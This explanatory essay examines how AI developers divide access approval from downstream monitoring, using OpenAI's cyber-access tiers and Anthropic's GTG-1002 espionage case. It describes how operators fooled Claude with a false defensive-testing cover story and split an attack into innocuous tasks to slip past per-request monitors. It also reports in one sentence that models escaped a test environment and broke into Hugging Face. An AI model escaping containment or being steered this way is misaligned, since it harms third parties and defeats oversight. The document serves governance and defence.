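# Separating access approval from downstream monitoring in AI deployment

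## The two roles and how they depend on each other

Companies that develop powerful AI models open some to anyone with an account, others only to applicants they have vetted, and a few only to organisations on a short list. Restricting access creates two jobs. Access approval is deciding whether a person or organisation may use, fine-tune or download a model, and on what conditions. (Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data, which changes how it behaves.) Downstream monitoring is watching what recipients do after approval, investigating warning signs and acting on them.

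The approver decides who gets access to a model, and the monitor tracks how it is used afterwards. The recipient is the person or organisation that gets access, together with any staff or customers who use the model through it. At a small developer, one engineer can be both approver and monitor, reading both the applications and the usage logs. Larger operations tend to split the jobs between teams, and sometimes another company or a government office does one of them. How well a split works depends a good deal on what the approver and the monitor tell each other.

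### One request, from application to revocation

A security firm of forty people might want a model with strong hacking skills to test its clients' networks for weaknesses. The developer runs the model on its own computers, so it is also the host. The firm would send its requests through an API, an interface that returns the model's answers without giving the firm the model itself.

The firm states its name and purpose when it applies. The approver then runs a know-your-customer check, a practice that began in banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal about access to very large computing clusters, defines this as verifying a client's identity and intent before providing them a sensitive service. Identity is easier to verify than intent. The approver can look up a company number in a public register in a few minutes, but no register records whether the firm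 will test only networks whose owners have hired it.

The approver has options between full access and refusal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a developer that keeps two versions of a model, one with a dangerous capability and one without. Users who pass review reach the more capable version through a separate, secured address, and everyone else gets the other version. The approver can also attach conditions, such as a cap on requests, a list of named staff, or a ban on testing anyone but paying clients. The approver then writes an approval record, which states the user's identity and purpose, the conditions, and any doubts.

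Once the security firm starts work, the host logs its requests against its account. Suppose an automated filter flags a request from the firm for code that would break into a regional bank. The log shows an investigator the request, the time and the account, but not whether the bank is a client. The approval record might show this if the approver asked for a client list or at least the name of someone to call. Depending on the answer, the investigator closes the alert, narrows the firm's access or revokes it. Ideally, the investigator also tells the approver what happened, since a similar firm may be applying next.

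*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access by capability, gives the reason for linking these steps. As models become more capable, an identifiable person should answer for each use, a record of the use should exist, and someone should be able to step in. This requires both access approval and downstream monitoring. An investigator needs the verified identity to trace a logged use beyond an account name, and the approver needs the log to find out what the customer went on to do.

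The power to detect misuse is also separate from the power to stop it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, classifies monitoring as a mechanism that observes and access control, including its revocation procedures, as one that constrains. Within one company the difference may hardly matter, because the investigator who finds the misuse can usually get the account closed the same day. When separate organisations handle monitoring and access, the monitor can have complete logs but no way to cut anyone off.

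### Four ways to divide the work

The mildest way to separate the two roles is to assign them to different teams in one company. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed restricting access to trusted users as a containment strategy, and put usage monitoring and enforcement under deployment mitigations. The update treats the two as different kinds of work, though it lists safeguards rather than describing how teams are organised. Teams in the same company can share a database, and one executive can settle their disputes. But both teams work for a company that earns money from every customer it approves.

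When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the two split the work of approving access and monitoring use. According to *Beyond Training*, customers' access to models on Amazon's Bedrock service depends on their Amazon account and role. Google's Vertex AI requires a consent step before customers can use some advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The developer may decide which customers qualify, but the cloud company receives their requests, and the contract between the two determines how much of the request log the developer sees.

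A developer and a customer split the approval role when the customer is a large organisation with thousands of users. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway, a single point through which an organisation routes its staff's requests to several vendors' models. The organisation sets rules for who may use which model, how much they may spend and how fast. Each rule is attached to a leader and covers everyone below that leader in the reporting chain, so a reorganisation changes people's access without any edit to the policy. The gateway applies the access rules before it issues any vendor credential. In effect, the customer has become an approver for its own staff, and a better informed one than the vendor could be. Yet none of these rules depends on what the employee wants the model for, and a vendor that knows only the customer's credential may be unable to tell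 one employee from another.

A public body and a company divide the two roles when officials choose who gets access and the company runs the model. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration, about twenty at first, could use its new model GPT-5.6 Sol (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI complied with the procedure but objected to it as a long-term default. Officials can draw on intelligence about an applicant that no company has, but they do not run the servers, so they must ask the company what the applicant did after gaining access.

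Several of these divisions can apply to the same model. One company may train it, another may host it, a government may choose the customers, and each customer may decide which of its staff get access. An investigator would then have to gather information from four organisations to find out who typed a particular request and why they had access.

### Structured access, and who should run it

Much of this vocabulary comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), written when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was the leading example. The paper starts from the idea that a trained model is both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, hands over the information. Anyone with a copy can run it, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer who keeps the weights and answers requests over the internet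 lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Structured access is this second arrangement, with rules about who may use the tool and for what.

Shevlane divides the rules into use controls and controls on modification and reproduction. Modification controls protect the use controls, since a user who can retrain a private copy can train the restrictions out of it. Use controls may be part of the model itself or of the procedure around it. A developer that does not want its model diagnosing patients could strip the medical text out of the training data, or vet its users and turn away those who plan to diagnose. Vetting is less crude, but it works only if somebody can later find out what the users did. With a hosted model, the developer can monitor requests, block people who break the rules and change the rules over time. Shevlane concludes that the developer has no direct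 way to monitor the use of software that runs on the user's own machine.

He raises the objection that this concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling access. He replies that other actors could make the decisions instead, or governments could regulate them, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to minors and leaves the shopkeeper to check. He also suggests a shared repository of models for developers too small to build their own controls. A single body would oversee it, both deciding who gets access to each model and monitoring whether users comply.

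That last proposal moves both approval and monitoring from the developer to a single new body. This addresses the developer's interest in sales, but the new body would be investigating recipients it had approved. Much of the discussion of "independent" oversight conflates independence from the company with the monitor's independence from the approver, and an arrangement can easily have one without the other.

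Kembery and Reed (2024) examined access approval in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*. Safety frameworks are the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Kembery and Reed found that access decisions were often ad hoc and opaque. In its framework, for instance, OpenAI mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. They also pointed out that a company might prefer looser access rules to gain more paying customers, even if those rules also help malicious users.

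Kembery and Reed's remedy is a Responsible Access Policy, which each company would write into its framework. The policy centres on a grid. The columns are styles of access (a chat window, an ordinary API, a fine-tuning API and a download of the weights), and the rows are groups of users, from governments and AI safety institutes to the general public. The company fills in each cell by evaluating what that group could do with that style of access. It then commits in advance to the conditions under which it will extend a style of access to a group ("roll-forward") or withdraw it ("roll-back"). Where the evidence for a cell is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a trial period on a closely monitored API. They urge particular caution with weights because a company cannot withdraw access to them once they have been downloaded.

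A roll-back condition has no effect unless someone can notice that recipients have met it. Kembery and Reed's policy is mostly for approvers. They ask companies to name the groups accountable for access decisions, but they say little about who should watch the recipients or what the approver should tell that person.

Companies have since adopted parts of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework covering Nvidia's NeMo customisation tool that lists authenticated API keys, caps on requests and know-your-customer screening for users with high output needs. It also includes a commitment to restrict unsafeguarded fine-tuning of frontier models. The review found little evidence that the containment measures would be sufficient and gave the framework a score of zero on that criterion. Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper called access control in AI an emerging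 area and left the design of the review process as an open question for developers. OpenAI has gone further for cybersecurity. According to its cybersecurity action plan, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme grades applicants by trust, mission need and defensive impact. These criteria at least begin to define "trusted". Overall, written procedures for approving access seem to have advanced more than any public account of how approvers and monitors work together.

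### A worked example

How much the roles depend on each other is partly a matter of arithmetic. The figures below are illustrative and describe no real programme.

Suppose 10,000 honest people and 10 malicious ones apply for a restricted model. The approver rejects 500 of the honest applicants and 7 of the malicious ones. That leaves 9,500 honest users and 3 malicious ones with access. The monitor's filters flag 2 of the 3 malicious users and 1% of the honest ones, which adds 95 false alerts. Investigators have 97 alerts to review, of which about 2% are correct. At two hours per alert, they spend 194 hours to catch two people.

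The filter in this example flags two thirds of the malicious users and only one honest user in a hundred. But honest users outnumber malicious ones by more than three thousand to one, so even this small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Strict approval does little to change this. If the approver had admitted everyone, the monitor would have had 100 false alerts instead of 95.

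The approval record helps much more, because investigators can quickly dismiss many alerts if they can see that a flagged user is a registered security firm with a stated client. Suppose the record lets them cut false alerts from 1% of honest users to 0.2%. Then 19 false alerts remain beside the 2 correct ones, and investigating all 21 takes 42 hours. Catching each malicious user now takes 21 hours of investigation, down from 97.

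The measure of the whole system is the share of malicious applicants who escape both checks:

joint miss rate = P(missed at approval) × P(missed by monitoring, given missed at approval)

In the example that is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, or one malicious applicant in ten. Using the monitor's miss rate for malicious users in general as the second factor would be a mistake, because only those who got past the approver reach the monitor. They are likely to be better prepared than the seven who were rejected, and they may have been approved on the basis of the same documents the monitor will consult.

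Suppose the three malicious users each gave the approver a forged employment letter from a security firm, and the approver added the letters to the approval record. When the filter flags two of the users, the investigator checks the record, concludes that their activity is normal for a security firm, and closes the alerts. The monitor now misses all three users, so the second factor rises from 1/3 to 1 and the joint miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the same as with no monitoring.

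A monitor can guard against this by rechecking some of the alerts that the record would close, using evidence that did not come from the applicant. The last row of the table shows the results if investigators recheck a random half of these alerts and every recheck exposes the forgery.

| What the monitor does | Alerts to investigate | Hours | Malicious applicants who escape both checks, out of 10 |
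|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the approval record | 97 | 194 | 1 |
| Uses an accurate record | 21 | 42 | 1 |
| Uses a record containing the forged letters | 19 | 38 | 3 |
| Uses the forged record, but rechecks half of the alerts it would close | 58 | 116 | 2 (on average) |

The month with the forged record has the lightest workload in the table. A manager who judged the monitoring team by how quickly it cleared alerts would rank that month the best of the four. Sharing records saves work but can also pass the approver's mistakes on to the monitor.

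Companies often describe their safeguards as layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm or raise an alarm. It also reports that the company now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployments. The formula shows that two layers multiply their strength only to the extent that they fail for different reasons, which can't be determined by counting the layers.

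### Monitoring in practice: GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of downstream monitoring. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Threat Intelligence, a dedicated team in Anthropic's Safeguards organisation that investigates real cases of misuse, traced the activity to a group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

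The operators had built a framework that gave Claude a series of small technical tasks, such as scanning a network, testing a password or sorting data, each of which looked legitimate in isolation. They also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the humans chose targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

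The sustained activity exposed the operators. At its peak the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure the next day.) Over the following ten days the team mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers, the automated filters that flag suspicious requests, and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

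In this case a single company, Anthropic, had the logs, a specialist team, the power to close accounts and an incentive to use it, which is nearly everything a monitor could want. But it could see only what the group did with Claude, and not any other model the operators may have used. Anthropic's own account of the campaign names none of the targets and gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed. The case is good evidence of how an investigation runs but poor evidence of how many such campaigns a monitor misses, because a company can report only the ones it found. Anthropic has continued to find them. The malware catalogue Malpedia attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

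The claim of defensive testing is a cruder version of the forged letter in the worked example. According to Anthropic, the operators made the claim to the model rather than to a person reviewing an application, and it deceived the model for long enough to get the campaign started. An approver might have asked for proof, and a state-backed group might well have supplied some. But no letter would have explained several requests a second against some thirty organisations in different countries. Volume and tempo come from the logs and don't depend on what the applicant said about itself, so they are useful even when the approval record looks sound.

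### Why separate the roles, and what it costs

The usual argument for a separate monitor is that people dislike finding fault with their own decisions. If a customer turns out to be a criminal, the person who approved them will be questioned about it, so an approver who also investigates customers is tempted to interpret ambiguous alerts in the customer's favor. People have long had the same worry about the US Food and Drug Administration, which both approves medicines and judges their safety once patients take them.

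Canadian aviation is an older example. For many years the Department of Transport set safety standards, operated airports and air traffic control, and licensed carriers and crews. It also investigated crashes. Concern about the department's independence grew until the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) cites the episode as a practical case of a theory economists had already been developing for some years.

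The theory concerns capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it is supposed to control. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) assumed that regulators may be self-interested and proposed splitting the regulatory tasks, and the means of monitoring, among several regulators. Each one then knows only part of what there is to know about the firm. Hiriart and colleagues explain that this separation leaves each side of a corrupt bargain unsure what the other regulators know, so the firm strikes worse deals and the public has to pay less to keep everyone honest.

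Hiriart and colleagues then divided the roles by time instead of subject matter, which is closer to the split between approval and monitoring. In their model, a firm can take costly care to make an accident less likely, or skip it. An inspector may check the firm before any accident, and an investigator may check it after one. Both can take bribes to hide negligence. The state can outbid the bribe by rewarding the inspector for reporting, and the question is how large the reward must be.

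Let S be what a negligent firm expects to lose if the inspector reports it. A bribe of size b is worth only k(b) to the inspector, and k flattens as b grows, because large payments are harder to hide. If a single body makes both checks, the firm can spread its bribe evenly over everything that might happen later, and the state must offer a reward of k(S) to beat it. Now give the later check to someone else. A successful investigation would expose the bribe as well as the negligence, so paying in that event is wasted money. The firm can usefully pay only in the remaining cases, which have probability α. To offer the same expected sum it must pay S/α each time, and larger payments lose more in the hiding. The state then needs to offer only

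α × k(S/α), which is less than k(S) when α is below 1 and k flattens.

With the invented values k(b) = b − b²/2, S = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the reward falls from 0.375 to about 0.344, a saving of about 8%. The model also has a less expected implication: when one corruptible body does both jobs, the best policy includes no investigations after accidents. Such investigations become worthwhile with separate bodies, because the prospect of one makes the earlier inspector harder to bribe.

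The result depends on its assumptions. If the inspector's loss on a bribe grew only in proportion to its size, the two rewards would be equal and separation would have no benefit. The main version also assumes that each monitor expects the other to be honest. When Hiriart and colleagues relax that assumption, the state has to pay the later investigator as well. The model does not fit AI exactly, either. Its early inspector checks how careful a firm is but does not decide whether to let it operate, and an AI company's approver is more likely to be tempted by a sales target than by a bribe. Two teams at one company both gain when sales go up. Separating them weakens the approver's personal stake in a past decision but does not change the company's stake in its revenue. On this reasoning, the theory supports an outside monitor much more strongly than a second internal team.

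There is little empirical evidence, but it points the same way as the theoretical models. *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* examined the United States' split of one maritime agency into two and found strong evidence that investors considered the change bad for ocean carriers. This suggests that investors expected regulators to become less friendly to the carriers. The test relied on share prices, which reflect investors' expectations, so it does not establish that regulation improved afterwards.

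Separation also has drawbacks, which the same economists acknowledge. A new agency has a fixed cost, and Hiriart and colleagues expect separation to raise regulatory budgets, since both bodies will investigate more. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) modelled a single firm and found that having two regulators instead of one reduced the firm's excess profit but made the resulting allocation less efficient. Governments do not always judge separation worthwhile. The US Department of Energy at one point merged the office that wrote its safety guidance with the office that checked on safety, though Hiriart and colleagues had some doubts about the move.

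For AI models, the bigger drawback of separating the roles is probably lost information. In the worked example, the approval record is worth 152 hours of investigators' time, and all of that benefit is lost if the record stays with the approver. Privacy law, commercial secrecy or incompatible databases could each keep it there without anyone intending it. Approvers also lose information if they never hear which recipients the monitor caught. They cannot learn which of the documents they accepted were false, and will go on accepting them.

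When the approver's record does reach the monitor, it helps if the approver has marked which facts it verified and which it took from the application. The investigator in the forged letter case closed the alert because the record didn't make this distinction. The approver could have written "employment letter supplied by applicant, not confirmed with employer" in a few seconds, and the investigator would have known to call the employer.

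Splitting the jobs between two organisations also blurs responsibility, which is clear when one team does both. If a malicious recipient causes harm, the approver can say that it relied on monitoring to catch what the application form could not, and the monitor can say that it reasonably trusted a customer whom somebody else had vetted. Both may be telling the truth, and each may even have relaxed its own checks because the other existed. The figures of 0.3 and 1/3 would then no longer hold, and the joint miss rate would rise without either organisation having broken a rule.

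## OpenAI: from reviewing applications to vetting users of cyber tools

OpenAI has changed the balance between approval and monitoring twice, in opposite directions. With GPT-3, it first screened developers and their products, then relaxed the screening once it trusted its monitoring more. With its cybersecurity programme in 2026, it checked customers more closely so that it could relax its automatic filters for those who passed.

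### Reviewing products built on GPT-3

OpenAI opened its API to developers and researchers in June 2020 as a private beta. According to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, applicants described their background and their reasons for wanting access, and the waitlist grew to tens of thousands of people. OpenAI admitted them in batches and watched how they used the model. Admitted developers could experiment, but OpenAI reviewed each product before they could offer it to the public.

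On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waitlist but kept the product review. Any developer in a supported country could then sign up and start immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to its progress on safeguards. The improvements it listed for that year included models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter for developers. The number of developers may also have mattered, though OpenAI did not give it as a reason. VentureBeat put GPT-3's use that March at more than 300 apps and tens of thousands of developers, which is too many developers for a few reviewers to get to know, even if they could read 300 product descriptions.

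A few months later, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explained more directly that OpenAI had ended the waitlist after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The post still listed use-case review among OpenAI's safeguards, along with usage caps. Neither post gives a date for the end of the product review.

The 2022 post also describes what monitoring found. OpenAI had written its guidelines and built its detection tools around the harms its researchers expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. It stopped hundreds of actors, many of whom were using the models for other purposes. Some used GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products, and others had it act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common, and it admitted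 to responding slowly in some cases because it had no clear policy on them.

Early on, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long texts by hand. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. Without the pilot, reviewers could have kept enforcing the cap indefinitely. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

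These findings are good evidence that a review based on expected harms will miss other harms. They are weaker evidence about how well the review worked, because OpenAI did not report how many of the hundreds of actors had passed a product review, how many had never applied for one, or how many it failed to catch.

### Who can join Trusted Access for Cyber

By early 2026 OpenAI's models could work on a programming task for hours or days without help. This made them useful for finding security flaws, but it also worsened an old problem, which is that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" reads the same whether the sender wrote the code or stole it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to stop attackers had hindered honest security work. On 5 February it launched a pilot that addressed this by learning more about the sender.

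Individuals, businesses and governments apply by different routes. An individual must be at least 18 and complete an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes this as a government ID check and know-your-customer checks, run through the verification company Persona, along with signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Any employee of a business can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. The business describes its security work and intended tasks, and names the OpenAI account it will use. The administrator must also show a government ID and supply basic business information.

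OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. According to OpenAI's help page, a large contract does not guarantee approval, and customer support cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. These limits protect the decision from pressure by sales or support staff, but they also make it hard for an honest applicant to understand or correct a mistaken refusal.

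On 14 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers for users willing to undergo further checks. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions that could also analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI argued that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and wanted to base access on objective criteria that it could increasingly automate.

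In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of cybersecurity tools and services, and Trusted Access became the access programme within it. Since 10 August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Red is for approved organisations, though some individuals have access as an exception.

### What approval unlocks

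A filter outside an OpenAI model may block a cybersecurity request or send it to another model, or the model itself may refuse because OpenAI trained it to. Blue mainly relaxes the filters, while Red adds models trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack that exploits the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the attack code and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but declines to run the attack against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive model, builds the live attack and verifies it on a local test server.

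The live request, as OpenAI published it, contains a web address but no evidence that the user is allowed to attack it. A person reviewing the request would need the approval record, and even that might cover only the user's general line of work. OpenAI's terms limit users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but the model in the example could not check that permission from the request alone.

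OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers by measuring how often models completed a set of advanced requests, including ones to chain attacks together, bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose first customers the Trump administration had approved, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

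OpenAI designed this test and did not publish the number of requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between 2% and 95% is too large to be just a result of how the test was designed. An attacker who wants help with the hardest tasks would gain very little from Blue access but would get almost all of that help with Red. Relaxing the filters raises the joint miss rate, because later safeguards become more likely to miss the malicious applicants who deceived the approver. To keep the overall risk the same, OpenAI has to make the Red check much stricter than the Blue one or monitor Red users much more closely.

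By late November 2026, the tiers worked as follows.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
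| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's general-purpose flagship, and many of its users have no interest in hacking. OpenAI delayed its release in August after safety testing found critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). It eventually released one model with different safeguards for different users. People without approval can use Astra for ordinary work but get the usual cyber refusals, while an organisation with Red approval can reduce refusals for its staff.

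The exception in the table applies to staff whose organisation holds Red approval but has given them only Blue. They too get fewer refusals on Astra when they turn Daybreak on. An administrator who chose Blue to keep junior staff away from the riskier functions might not expect this. OpenAI did not carry the exception over to GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red for the request itself. In mid-November, though, it was also working to give Blue users in general fewer refusals on Astra.

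The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November. In addition to Red approval, an organisation needs separate approval for the model, and its API requests must come from internet addresses on an agreed list. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, also describes more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI during high-risk work and additional monitoring for rule-breaking. The address list should make a stolen key of little use to someone outside the agreed addresses, at least through the API, but it does not block an employee working from one of them.

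### Hardware keys and lost approvals

An identity check has limited value if a criminal can take over the account afterwards. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI's first account-security rule required individuals using the most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter way of signing in. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away their credentials.

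OpenAI then began requiring a physical key, a small device that stores a sign-in credential nobody can copy. Biometric Update and OpenAI's August announcement both give 1 September as the start date for individual accounts, but a November version of OpenAI's troubleshooting page lists a deadline of 1 October for people who already had individual access. The later page is the better guide for existing members. The September date probably still holds for new applicants, although OpenAI does not say so explicitly. Neither date applies to access that an organisation obtained for its staff, which has its own onboarding process. But people with individual approval still need the key even if they belong to a company's workspace.

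Anyone who turns off the security settings or no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval. To regain it, they must verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account and their old chats. This revocation is easy to automate because it depends on a fact OpenAI can check, whereas deciding whether a penetration tester attacked the wrong network takes an investigation.

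OpenAI has also revoked approvals because of its own mistake. According to the troubleshooting page, a technical problem in the verification process led OpenAI to remove access from the affected Blue accounts and ask their owners to reapply. OpenAI apologised but did not say how many accounts were affected or what had gone wrong. Both facts would have been useful to a separate monitor, as would knowing whether any of the accounts had done anything suspicious before losing access.

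OpenAI has published very few figures on the programme. It mentioned thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April, and "thousands" of security professionals in November. Its announcements and help pages for the programme don't give the number of applications, refusals, revocations or review staff. They also don't specify which team investigates alerts or whether that team can read the application forms. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but four years later outsiders still can't tell what share of applicants the approver refuses.

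User complaints are only a rough measure of how many honest people the programme hinders. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers find Blue too limited. They argue that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed.

### The enterprise addendum, clause by clause

An organisation that joins also accepts a contract addendum. Its English text accompanies every edition of the application form, including the Lithuanian one, OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui* ("Request trusted access for cybersecurity"). According to the form's introduction, the programme's checks are not expected to prevent all misuse. The addendum's six clauses divide up the work of dealing with the misuse that the checks don't prevent.

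Clause 1 covers the approval record. The customer guarantees that its application is true and must report any material change in writing while it uses the programme. Giving false information or failing to report a change is a material breach of contract. If the security firm from the earlier example is sold or begins a different kind of work, it should tell OpenAI, but this depends on someone at the firm remembering what was on the form.

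Under clause 2, only the customer's own personnel may use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. Clause 3 bans what OpenAI calls cyber abuse, which includes unauthorised access, credential theft, destructive software and help for sanctioned entities. It allows research, incident response and authorised testing, provided the activity doesn't enable real harm or target live systems without permission. The outcome of a dispute over a server scan could depend entirely on a permission letter held by the customer.

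Clause 4 makes the customer responsible for most of the daily supervision. OpenAI approves specific credentials: an organisation's account number, its API keys and individual user IDs. The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need for it, may not share credentials with outsiders, and is responsible for all activity under them. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised access or use. This includes any use outside the approved purposes, even by the customer's own employees.

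"All activities" seems broad enough to cover what the AI does on its own. If a customer's agent strayed from a client's network into a stranger's, clause 4 would apparently make the customer responsible, even if no employee had told the agent to go there. According to Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, the August tiers arrived weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the models with reduced cyber refusals. It encourages but does not require Daybreak customers who use Codex, now its coding agent, to switch on an automatic review of risky actions.

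Clause 5 lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, at its sole discretion, to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, or attach new conditions. The clause doesn't require a finding of misuse, a notice period or an appeal. This is close to ideal for a monitor, since OpenAI can act on a suspicion and investigate afterwards.

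Clause 6 requires the customer to cover OpenAI's liabilities, damages and costs, including reasonable legal fees, when these are payable to a third party because someone used the credentials in violation of the addendum. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from accepting such a clause.

Government users get a version called Government Trusted Access for Cyber, which has further terms. The work must be defensive and support an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure that a government has confirmed as needing protection. Contractors may take part, but only for that work, so they can't use the access for their own corporate security or build it into a product. OpenAI also rules out offensive operations, such as breaking into an adversary's systems, even for approved agencies.

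The ordinary programme is likewise for internal use only. Businesses that want to offer Daybreak's abilities to outside customers must go through a separate partner programme. Those that buy through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval.

### What the customer watches and what OpenAI can see

The addendum makes the customer a second approver as well as a monitor. After OpenAI approves an organisation, the new functions stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users, groups or projects. The administrator can remove an employee's access without waiting for OpenAI, and this usually takes effect within about 10 to 15 minutes. The customer also has information that OpenAI would have to ask for: who has left the company, which clients have signed permission letters and what each tester should be doing this week.

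OpenAI can still see some things that the customer may miss. Its filters process requests as they arrive, and it can link them to an approved account or key. It can also compare behaviour across customers, so if three unrelated accounts attacked the same hospital in one evening, only OpenAI could notice. It is less reliable at identifying individuals. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, approved organisations could connect trusted access to automated systems that build and test their software. Several engineers may use one such system, and the key would identify the project but not the person.

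OpenAI's investigators can't always see the contents of requests either. Some business customers use zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them, apart from a legal exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse. Daybreak approval doesn't grant zero data retention, but a customer can have both. OpenAI had warned in April that such arrangements might limit access to its more permissive models.

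In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its checks for these customers evaluated each interaction separately and so could miss serious risks that become visible only across several. The hackers whom Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 had exploited the same weakness by splitting an attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. OpenAI proposed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across interactions while honouring the no-retention promise.

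The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not public. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a white paper in September. By November it required Private Safety Processing for any customer using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. If the system works as described, this closes the monitoring gap for the most permissive model, but an automatic warning still gives an investigator much less information than a full log.

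In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic defended its recently announced plan to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models. It considered retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks spread over multiple requests. It expected customers to dislike the rule and saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's judgement deserves some weight because the company had a commercial reason to decide otherwise, but that judgement does not show that OpenAI's alternative fails.

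### Whether a customer will report itself

Clause 4 works well when an outsider steals a key, because the customer is a victim who wants help and has little to lose by reporting the theft. The harder case is an employee who used approved access to break into a stranger's server. The customer can deal with the immediate danger by disabling the employee's account the same day, but it must then decide whether to tell OpenAI.

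Suppose a report would certainly lead to a suspension that costs the company c. If it stays silent and OpenAI finds out anyway, it loses c plus a further amount d, for legal action and a permanent ban. Let p be the chance that OpenAI finds out. Reporting is cheaper when

c < p × (c + d), or equivalently p > c/(c + d).

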